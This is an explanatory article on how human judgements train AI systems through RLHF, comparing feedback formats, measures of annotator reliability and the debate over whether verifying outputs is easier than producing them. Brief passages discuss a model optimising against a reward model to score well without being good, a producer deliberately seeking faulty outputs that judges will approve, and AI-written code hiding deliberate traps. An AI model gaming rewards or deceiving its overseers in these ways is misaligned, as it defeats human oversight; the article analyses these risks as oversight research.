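# Using human judges to detect failures instead of specifying fixes in AI training

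## How human judgement trains an AI system, and what a judge can be asked for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model starts out as a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, and at that stage it continues a question as readily as it answers one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which such a model may follow with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training is everything developers do to turn that network into a useful assistant. During post-training, people judge what the model wrote, and developers use their judgements to train the model or measure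 how good it is.

A judge's response can range from "this is wrong" to a complete answer written from scratch. What developers ask for depends partly on what judges do well.

### Three steps of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT with a team of about 40 contractors. The recipe has three steps.

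The first is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good answers from scratch, called demonstrations, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13,000 prompts to reproduce such answers token by token. The objective is the same next-token prediction as before, but on much better text. The model learns to imitate whatever a demonstration contains, including any mistakes.

In the second step the contractors chose instead of writing. They ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks down into pairs (six pairs from four outputs, 36 from nine), and OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. For two outputs A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

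$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which treats each item as having a hidden strength and each judgement as a noisy comparison of these strengths. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices the judges made. A gap of 1 in A's favour predicts that about 73% of judgements will go to A, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores does not change it, and the comparisons cannot show whether A and B are both excellent or both useless. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Teach You*, object to preferences for this reason, and add that a preference does not show how to improve either output.

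The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model from the first step assigns to it. The second term penalises drift away from the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is needed because the reward model only approximates the judges, and a model that optimises hard against an approximation will find answers that score well without being good. OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward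 model scoring the answers instead of the contractors and no human labelling. Any habit of judgement the reward model learned in step two, sound or not, is therefore applied at scale in step three.

Ouyang and colleagues found that judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, an untuned model of the same size, 85% of the time. Judges even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

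According to Lambert, models now write most of the demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because a strong model produces better answers at scale than most human writers can. AI systems also supply many of the preferences, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly skip the reward model and let a program check the answer. The human contribution has therefore shifted from writing towards judging. This shift is weak evidence about what people are good at, since cost alone could explain much of it.

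### One wrong summary, six responses

Suppose a source text says that a drug halved hospital admissions, but an AI system summarises it as "The drug halved deaths." A developer can make any of six requests to a judge who has both texts.

| Request | The judge's response |
|---|---|
| **Flag:** is the summary wrong? | "Yes." |
| **Error marking:** which words are wrong? | The judge highlights "deaths". |
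| **Critique:** what is wrong, and why? | "The source has a result for hospital admissions. It has no result for deaths." |
| **Preference:** which is better, this summary (A) or "The drug reduced hospital admissions" (B)? | "B." |
| **Edit:** correct the summary. | "The drug halved hospital admissions." |
| **Demonstration:** here is the source; write a summary. | "Patients who took the drug had half as many hospital admissions as patients who did not." |

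The flag is the simplest of these. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback formats, describes this sort of verdict as a function that takes an input and an output and returns 0 or 1. Chat products collect such verdicts from ordinary users through thumbs-down buttons, and Lambert points to an algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that can train on single verdicts without pairing them. The InstructGPT contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about outputs, including whether an output contained a hallucination (invented information), which gives slightly more information than a flag because it names the kind of fault. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), another survey, notes that overall judgements are simple to give but obscure the specific error. In the drug case, "wrong" could refer equally to the name of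 the drug or the size of the effect.

Error marking removes that ambiguity. Professional translators already use it under a standard called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, marking each faulty span and recording the error's type and severity. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a Portuguese sentence about the best food in the world that is translated into English as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The word "worst" is a major accuracy error, and "are" is a minor fluency error. Judges can mark the steps of a mathematical argument in the same way. But they would have no words to highlight if, for example, the drug summary had left out a serious side effect.

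A critique can cover omissions and give reasons. Borges and colleagues borrow a distinction from education research between verification, which only classifies an answer as right or wrong, and elaboration, which is everything else a teacher might add. A critique is mostly elaboration, often with a verdict, whereas a flag is only verification. For *HelpSteer3*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for critiques of two to ten sentences that opened with a fixed phrase grading the response from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".

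A critique may or may not propose a fix, and one project recorded the critique and the fix separately. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers checked AI summaries of news articles in a fixed order. The worker decided whether the summary contained a factual error, classified the error, explained it, picked a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote an instruction for correcting it, and finally edited the summary with as few changes as possible. One summary said that a disputed scene of iguanas and snakes came from the television series *Planet Earth II*. The worker explained that the article never mentioned the series, wrote an instruction to remove the name, and then removed it. The scene did come from *Planet Earth II*, so the flag was correct only because the task counted any claim the article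 did not support as an error. The drug summary shows why the explanation and the instruction should be recorded separately, since "the source has no result for deaths" is compatible with either deleting the claim or replacing it.

A judge who states a preference doesn't have to explain it, and the preferred output may still be bad. Summary B in the table is true but leaves out the size of the effect. If B had been "The drug ended hospital admissions", a judge might still have picked it over A, and the data would have recorded a false sentence as the winner. Some datasets reduce this risk by adding a flag for bad outputs to the preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and could also flag both as invalid.

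The two remaining responses, the edit and the demonstration, both supply a fix, and people sometimes use the words interchangeably. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) separates them formally. A demonstration does not depend on any particular output of the system. A correction is a change $\Delta$ to a given output $\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta$ is better than $\xi$. This definition assumes that the change improves the output, without requiring the result to be correct.

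### A sound flag with a bad fix

Judges do not always improve a summary when they edit it. For example, the same judge might flag the same summary and correctly mark "deaths" as the error, but then change the sentence to "The drug halved hospital stays," which is no improvement.

The edit has changed the meaning again. Suppose 100 patients without the drug and 50 patients with it were admitted to hospital for six days each. Admissions have halved, but each stay is as long as before. Many readers of the edited summary will conclude that patients now go home after three days. The judge knew what the source text was about and chose a phrase that seemed close enough.

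The edit's effect on training depends on how the developer uses it. Using it as a target for supervised fine-tuning does direct harm, because the model learns to write "hospital stays" instead of "hospital admissions". Using it as the preferred version in a pair, with "halved deaths" as the rejected one, is easier to defend, because the edited version is at least about hospitals. A developer who discards the edit still has a correct flag and a correct error marking.

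NVIDIA's annotators produced bad edits of another kind. Wang and colleagues gave the critiques to separate editors, who were supposed to revise each response accordingly. Early on, many editors ignored the critique and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The team sent such work back, and ended up with 3,274 responses that had both a bad edit and a reworked good one. The bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by about 33. The team's explanation is that deleting text is easier than writing it. Because the set contains only tasks where an edit had already failed, it can't be used to calculate an error rate, but it is evidence that a person given an adequate description of a fault may still not fix it.

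In the same project, the team did not give editors any response that most judges had rated "not helpful", reasoning that it would need a complete rewrite. Judges can flag an output however bad it is, but editing only makes sense when some of the output is worth keeping.

### Are people more reliable at the start of the list than at its end?

The six requests are ordered roughly from the least work for the judge to the most, though a preference could equally well come second, since the judge doesn't have to locate anything. Lambert gives the standard reason for relying on the requests that take less work, which is that it is "far easier" for people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Writers have a similar rule that readers are right about problems and wrong about remedies. If that holds for the people who judge AI outputs, developers should ask them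 to detect failures and get the fixes from somewhere else.

The first question is whether people are more reliable at flagging failures than at fixing them. The second is whether that would make flags the better training signal. It might not, because a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information even when it is always right, and an edit that is usually right may teach a model more.

The answers depend first on what "reliable" means. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. The share of judgements that are correct can also mislead. In the news collection that Liu and colleagues assembled, 71% of the summaries contained a factual error, so a judge who flagged every summary without reading any would have been right 71% of the time and never missed a faulty one.

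They also depend on who supplies the fix. A flag on "The drug halved deaths" doesn't provide the correct sentence, which another person or a stronger model might write. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce it by chance. If one draft in ten has "admissions" instead of "deaths", rejecting the other nine is enough to steer the model towards the correction, but flags can't do this if no draft ever contains it.

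Judgements also depend on whether the judge can see the fault. The judge of the drug summary had the source text. Without it, even a careful reader would accept "The drug halved deaths", because the sentence is fluent and plausible. Some faults can't be seen in the text under any conditions. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors to answer yes or no to whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text.

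## Finding a fault, explaining it and fixing it: definitions and measures of reliability

Whether people detect failures more reliably than they fix them depends on where detection ends and fixing begins, and on what "reliable" means. Flagging a failure sometimes comes close to specifying the fix, and "reliable" has at least four meanings.

### Four acts

A fault is a way an output falls short of some standard, such as correct spelling or accuracy to a source text. Detecting a fault means noticing that the output falls short somewhere, as when a judge only flags the output. Locating it means picking out the part that has to change, as in error marking. Explaining it means stating which standard the output breaks and how. Fixing it means giving what would have met the standard, as in an edit or a demonstration.

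Writers can fix faults they never detected, so fixing a fault does not always depend on finding and explaining it first. In *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Becker describes a 1986 experiment in which Linda Flower and colleagues gave students, teachers and professional writers a coach's letter with planted problems and asked them to turn it into a handout for new students. The expert writers detected only 58% of the planted problems, but 91% of the planted problems were gone from their finished handouts. Flower's team suggested that a writer who finds one large problem stops looking for others, and that a writer who finds very many saves effort by rewriting everything. Either way, the rewriting removes faults the writer hadn't noticed. At least for experts, this counts against a simple version of the claim that people detect faults better than they fix them.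 But the 91% covers only the planted problems, and the students added many new ones as they rewrote.

### Cases where the acts run together

How much work remains after a judge locates an error depends on how many plausible replacements there are. A judge who marks the word "recieve" has almost fixed it, because only one spelling is right. In the drug summary, marking "deaths" rules out only that word, and the judge must still choose among admissions, stays, infections and anything else a drug might halve.

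Omissions are harder to classify. The judge has no word to mark, and anyone who explains the omission ("the summary doesn't mention the liver damage") has also said what to add. Software researchers have the same difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) follows the custom of treating the lines a programmer changed to fix a bug as the bug's true location. When the fix adds a line, that location doesn't exist in the faulty program, so the study accepts only places within the same scope as the new line (for example, the same function). Under this custom, a bug's location can't be identified until the bug has been fixed, and a different fix might give a different location.

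Omissions also seem to be hard to judge. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 university students rate machine translations from German on a five-point scale and 14 others choose between two translations. The students who gave ratings tended to disagree about translations with omissions, and found obvious mistakes such as over-literal wording easier to judge.

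A preference between two outputs doesn't fit any of the four acts, because the judge may have seen a fault in the rejected output or may just have liked the tone of the chosen one.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable, gets the correct answer that it isn't, and presses thumbs-down. The flag is mistaken if the button means "this answer is wrong", but accurate if it means "I am unhappy with this answer". The game designer Raph Koster reads players' complaints in the second way. He writes in *On getting criticism*, "I've never gotten a piece of feedback that was wrong", because whatever players felt was true for them. On this reading, flags are reliable by definition, but developers can't infer from that reliability whether the output met any other standard. Developers therefore have to say which standard a flag refers to before they can count mistaken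 flags.

When a fault is a matter of taste, there may be many good ways to fix it. Ten judges could agree that a wedding speech is dull and then write ten different speeches, all better than the original. The differences between their speeches would not be evidence that any of the judges had failed.

### Four senses of "reliable"

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar whose agreement measure is widely used, distinguishes three senses of reliability in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*: stability (a judge gives the same response to the same item later), replicability (different judges working independently give the same response) and accuracy (responses match a trusted standard). He regards replicability as stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy. Researchers mostly measure replicability because they rarely have a trusted standard.

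Checking whether judges agree with their own earlier scores helps to explain why they disagree with each other. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rescored a random subset of images after five months. The correlation between their old and new scores was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. Carelessness would have lowered both figures, so some of the disagreement between people probably reflects lasting differences in how they see the images.

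Judges can also agree for bad reasons. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do the same by encouraging superficial judgements. For example, judges told to flag every summary that contains a number would agree almost perfectly, but their flags would be useless for finding faults.

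Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an answer key. A judge can then make two kinds of mistake, a miss, which is failing to report a real fault, and a false alarm, which is reporting a fault that does not exist. But researchers can choose different keys. For the dataset *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate logically and explained each label, then judged which labels and explanations made sense, both their own and other people's. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses this second round to define an individual standard, under which a label is an error only if the person who gave it later rejects their own explanation. Under this standard, two judges can give opposite labels and both be accurate, which is impossible if every item has one true label.

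Some developers estimate judges' accuracy without an answer key. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair of outputs has a hidden true preference. Its algorithm infers that preference from the judges' votes, scores each judge by how often they voted for it, gives more weight to judges with high scores, and repeats until the estimates settle. In training, a unanimous pair then counts up to twice as much as an evenly split one, whereas standard methods treat a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote. Because the votes are the only evidence, if most judges overlook the same fault, the algorithm will tend to treat their verdict as correct and lower the score of the one judge who noticed it.

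The fourth sense of "reliable" is usefulness to the learner. Kreutzer and colleagues use "learnability" for how well a reward model trained on people's judgements can approximate them. Their student judges were on average more consistent with themselves when comparing pairs of translations than when rating them, though the difference could have been chance. Yet the reward model trained on the ratings better predicted how close a translation was to a human reference. Ratings of 800 translations were enough to improve the translation system. An earlier attempt with 148,000 star ratings from an e-commerce site had failed, and the researchers suspected that those ratings were too unreliable to learn from.

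### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same response. It flatters judges who would often have matched by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the judges disagree about the same items, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if all their responses were randomly shuffled. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

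Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with two judges, Meg and Owen, and ten items. If their responses are flags, Meg flags two items and Owen flags four, and they have only one flagged item in common. They give the same verdict on six items out of ten, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Of their 20 verdicts, 14 are "no fault" and six are "fault", and two verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability

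$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 14 \times 6}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.442$$

Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.4/0.442$, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree 60% of the time and do hardly better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a search for a rare kind of phrase that made up about 200 of 19,000 words and symbols. If two annotators each marked 200 words and symbols with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text, but their alpha would be slightly below zero.

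Researchers in computational linguistics commonly accept an alpha above 0.8 as reliable, but overall alpha can be close to that level even when agreement on some of the items is barely above chance. Artstein reports a study in which four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.786 overall, 0.794 for replies in which the character tried to answer the question, and 0.097 for replies in which it dodged the question. The raters agreed that evasive replies were generally less coherent, which kept the overall alpha high, but they did not agree on which evasive replies were better than others. Judges of AI outputs could similarly get a high alpha by separating gibberish from competent answers, even if they did not agree about the competent ones.

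A rise in alpha is ambiguous too. In *VariErr NLI*, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when annotators removed labels they no longer stood by, and to 0.69 when their peers' objections counted as well. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing the labels people disagree with leaves the ones they share. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling events in videos with an AI system's suggestions, notes that agreement may rise because either arbitrary or meaningful differences have gone. The study therefore measures disagreement about when an event starts and stops separately from disagreement about what it is.

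### Why flags and rewrites need different measures

To calculate alpha, researchers need a rule for how far apart two responses are. Two verdicts on whether to flag a fault either match or don't, but researchers have to choose how to compare rewrites. If they count only identical texts as agreement, "The drug halved hospital admissions" and "Patients on the drug had half as many hospital admissions" are a complete disagreement, although both are right.

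In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) tried four rules on the same set of crowdsourced translations from Japanese. Alpha was 0.17 with a rule based on shared word sequences, 0.28 with one that counts character edits, and 0.45 with one that uses a language model to compare meanings. Because alpha depends on the rule, an alpha of 0.45 for both rewrites and flags would not show that people are equally reliable at both. The same problem affects later comparisons of error marks with corrections in translation.

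Braylan and colleagues instead propose measuring how often two responses to the same item are closer together than nearly all pairs of responses to different items. By the language-model rule, this was true of about 90% of the translation pairs. This is strong evidence that the translators weren't writing at random, but it doesn't show that they translated correctly.

Checking each fix for correctness makes a distance rule unnecessary. In DBGBench, a collection of real software bugs with patches written by professionals, 75% of the patches for one bug were correct, and 81% for another. Even these figures aren't directly comparable with the accuracy of flags, because a coin toss gets about half of yes-or-no verdicts right, whereas a random change to a program almost never repairs it.

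### When is a flag probably right?

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are faulty, and a judge catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The judge flags seven faulty outputs and misses three. Of the 90 sound outputs, the judge flags nine and passes 81. So seven of the 16 flagged outputs (44%) are faulty, as are three of the 84 passed outputs (3.6%).

A judge who is right about 88 outputs in 100 thus produces flags that are wrong more often than not. The judge's ability is only part of the reason, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty to begin with. Here is the same judge with different base rates:

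| Faulty outputs | Flags that are right | Passed outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |
| 71% | 94% | 45% |

The last row uses the share of faulty summaries in the news collection from the previous section. This judge's flags are more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one in eight outputs is faulty. As an AI system improves, its faults become rarer, so the same judge's flags become less trustworthy and its passes more trustworthy.

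Requiring a second judge to agree makes a flag more reliable. If two such judges make their mistakes independently and the developer acts only when both flag an output, about 84% of the double flags are correct at a base rate of 10%, but this rule misses about half of the faulty outputs. Real judges are likely to make mistakes on the same difficult outputs, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

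False alarms also affect fixes. If the judge in the first example edits every flagged output, nine of the 16 edits will go to outputs without faults, and the three missed faults will get no edit. A study that gives people only faulty outputs to correct measures neither problem.

### How the instructions change the flags

Judges are rarely certain that something is wrong. They report a fault when their suspicion passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses and more false alarms, even though the judge's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones hasn't changed.

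Asking judges to find a fault lowers their threshold for reporting one. Koster has noticed that people always find something wrong when a designer asks them for feedback, because they feel they have failed otherwise. He therefore treats it as good news if several people raise the same minor complaint and nothing else. This is one designer's experience, but the same pressure could plausibly affect paid judges. The form can also raise the threshold if it requires a written explanation for every flag, because "no fault" is then the quickest answer, and James notes that flat payment per item rewards speed over accuracy.

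Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Its simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for sound outputs and an identical curve, shifted upwards, for faulty ones. For the judge in the example, the two curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If an instruction to look hard for faults made this judge flag 30% of sound outputs, the judge would also catch 90% of faulty ones. With 10 faults in 100 outputs, the judge would flag nine faulty outputs and 27 sound ones, so only a quarter of the flags would be right. If an instruction to flag only clear faults made the judge flag just 1% of sound outputs, about three quarters of the flags would be right, but the judge would miss seven of the 10 faults.

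Asking a judge to "find the error in this text" tells the judge that an error exists, so the result measures only whether the judge can locate an error, not whether the judge can detect that there is one. If the text is sound, any error the judge reports is a false alarm.

A preference judgment doesn't require a threshold, since the judge has to pick one output however weak the suspicion. Under the same assumptions, the judge in the example would choose a sound output over a faulty one 90% of the time. If the same judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on a batch in which half the outputs were faulty, only 80% of the verdicts would be right.

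## The argument that judging is easier than producing

AI researchers often shorten the standard reason for relying on human judges to "evaluation is easier than generation" or "verification is easier than generation". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an output is faulty, the fault shows in something the judge can see.
2. Recognising the fault takes less skill than producing a sound output.
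3. People can therefore supervise work that they could not do themselves.
4. After a judge rejects an output, the learner can find a better one.

A trial-and-error learner can find a better output only if it sometimes produces one, as with the drafts of the drug summary. Most disagreement about the argument is over what judges can see and how much skill they need to see it.

### The case for the argument

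In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and five colleagues assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the correct behaviour. If so, users can train an AI system to do things they can't do themselves, and work up from simple tasks to harder ones.

In this argument, "easier" means requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, and doesn't include accuracy. A manager who skims a report in five minutes has done less work than the analyst who spent a week writing it, even if the manager's verdict is wrong. Judging can therefore be easier than producing even when the judges' flags are unreliable.

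Leike and his colleagues named yes-or-no questions as an exception. If someone asks an AI system whether a bridge is safe and it answers "yes", a judge can evaluate the answer only by working out whether the bridge is safe, which was the original task. A judge who flags "yes" as wrong has also specified the fix, because the only other answer is "no". They thought judging would again be easier if the user also wanted an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

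In a 2022 blog post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that judging is easier than producing in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend far less time evaluating work than their employees spend doing it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, similarly thinks verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. He points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

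Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference where separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees nevertheless agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the papers rated highly enough for a talk. But if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still have agreed on 62.5% of them. On that assumption, 77% agreement gives an alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.39. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct, as Leike partly concedes when he limits his claim to the task of getting a paper into the conference.

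His examples also include cases where judging is not easier than producing. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills, so low-quality products flood the market. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. A computer can easily encrypt a photograph of a dog, but someone who has only the encrypted file will struggle to tell that it contains a dog.

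### Problems with solutions that are easy to check

Leike's first example, from computer science, is the problem of deciding whether any group of numbers in a list adds up to exactly zero. For a list of 30 whole numbers, some positive and some negative, checking a proposed group takes at most 29 additions, but finding one could mean trying more than a billion groups. Faster methods than trying every group exist, but no known method stays fast for every long list.

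NP is the class of yes-or-no questions, like this one, where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Whether P and NP are the same is an open problem, but most computer scientists believe that they differ. If they do, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

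The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this analogy draws only on problems whose solutions are easy to check, because NP is defined to include only those. If P and NP differ, then some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but it does not follow that the same is true of problems outside NP.

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. So solutions to this task are easy to generate but impossible to verify in general.

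Christiano replied with the example of a pile of sand. A worker asked to make a pile more than six inches tall can make one that is 12 inches tall. If the worker instead delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need precise instruments and a theory of what "tall" means to be sure it qualifies. But the customer can ask for a taller pile without being sure about this one. In the same way, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

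Others replied that whoever produces the solution should also supply the evidence. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to tell from the result that it is a product of exactly two primes. If the producer hands over the two primes, checking becomes easy. One commenter added that for a yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than answering, since a checker who can answer the question can ignore the proof and answer it directly. This last point doesn't carry over to tasks with many good outputs. A judge who can write an accurate summary of a drug trial may still not know whether someone else's summary is accurate.

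The first two replies change the judge's rule from "reject if you find a fault" to "reject unless you are convinced". Under the new rule, the judge may have to reject good work. Leike accepts that this drawback could be substantial and gives the example of a program that relies on some number being prime. If an AI system can reliably guess that the number is prime but can't give any evidence, the judge has to reject the program even if it would have worked.

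The stricter rule also doesn't help when the judge confidently approves a faulty output. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth considered only these outputs risky, not ones that leave the judge unsure, and thought a good judge would rarely make this mistake. Wentworth is more worried about it, because a producer who wants to deceive the judge will look for faulty outputs that the judge will confidently approve.

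### Refrigerators and desk chairs

Most of what people ask AI systems to do isn't a formal problem. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of choosing a refrigerator. He can't write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. Even if an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was the best, he wouldn't know whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

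A commenter agreed that the test doesn't exist but disputed what follows from this. If somebody could write a formula that scored refrigerators by Wentworth's values, a computer would score each one and pick the highest. Nobody knows the formula, and more computing power would not supply it. P versus NP therefore supports neither side in the case of refrigerators, or of most summaries and essays.

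In the post itself, Wentworth makes a broader claim. He believes that if he thoroughly researched almost anything in his house (a keyboard, flip-flops, the sink), he would find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the same of alignment research delegated to AI systems, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

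Several commenters replied that this is an argument against "verification is easy", whereas the advocates claim only that verification is easier than generation. One said that a keyboard's hidden flaws would matter to the argument only if making a better keyboard were easier than noticing the flaws. Another pointed out that people can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. A commenter also complained that Wentworth had misread Christiano, who thinks it is hard to verify whether a job candidate is any good.

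Wentworth answered with an example from his own experience. He had often sat at a desk with the screen at an awkward angle, adjusted to it without thinking, and had to work out hours later why his neck hurt. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* concludes that any product has some properties that are easy to check, and getting other people to produce those is easy, but they rarely include everything the buyer cares about.

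The commenters are right about the slogan, but Wentworth's point matters more for training. A developer who trains on flags needs them to track quality, and the fact that the judge would have built an even worse chair doesn't make the flags more accurate. The sore neck offers some support for asking people to detect failures instead of fixing them, since Wentworth noticed that something was wrong well before he could say what. So does his example of a product that fails at launch after 100 workers each build one part. Everyone can see the failure, but a worker who made a connector may never learn whether it was to blame. In both cases the flag is easy and correct, but it comes too late to prevent the harm and doesn't identify the part to change.

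Sometimes the judge can't see enough to detect the fault. Wentworth gives the example of a medical paper on how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics, but can't reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is true. Leike worries about code that might contain a deliberate trap. Nobody can safely run such code to see what happens, and he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the trap. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods.

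### One fault or none

A judge needs to find only one fault to reject an output, but needs to know that there are none to approve it. People on both sides of the argument call either task "judging", and much of their disagreement disappears when they distinguish the two.

Suppose an AI system claims that no group of numbers in the list of 30 adds up to zero. A single group that does refutes the claim, and a judge can check it in moments. If the claim is true, there may be no comparably short way to confirm it, and a judge without a shortcut would have to rule out a billion groups. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The programmer Dan Luu quotes him in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, but objects to people who conclude that informal reasoning about code is more important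 than testing it.

Checking that something has no faults is harder than checking that it has a particular fault. Christiano accepts that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but he thinks a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Leike relies on the same difference in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that people miss many bugs, but can much more easily decide whether something is a bug if a second AI system has pointed to it.

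This helps the judge with each reported fault, but a commenter objected that it never shows that the program is sound. An AI system reports a problem, the developer fixes it, and the system reports another. When the reports stop, either the program has no faults left or the system has failed to find the remaining ones. The fixes can also conflict. For example, changing a medical test so that it misses fewer cases can cause more false alarms.

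A small calculation shows how far the difference can go. Suppose an output has five faults and the judge has a 50% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The probability of noticing at least one, and so correctly rejecting the output, is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

If an output has five faults and a judge has an independent 0.5 chance of noticing each, the probability of noticing at least one is about 0.97, while the probability of noticing all five is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. The judge will almost certainly flag the output correctly, but if the same judge edits it by repairing only the faults they notice, they will almost certainly leave some in place. This is a reason to expect flags to be more reliable than fixes, but it applies mainly to bad outputs. If the output had only one fault, the judge would pass it half the time, so the advantage of flagging shrinks as a system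 improves and its outputs contain fewer faults.

Wentworth thinks everyday examples make judges look more capable than they are because nobody expects them to find everything. He says that if reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error in a paper, almost none would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI systems requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Leike adds that mistaken rejections and mistaken approvals have different consequences. A developer who rejects a sound proposal can generate another, but a developer who approves a faulty one may act on it.

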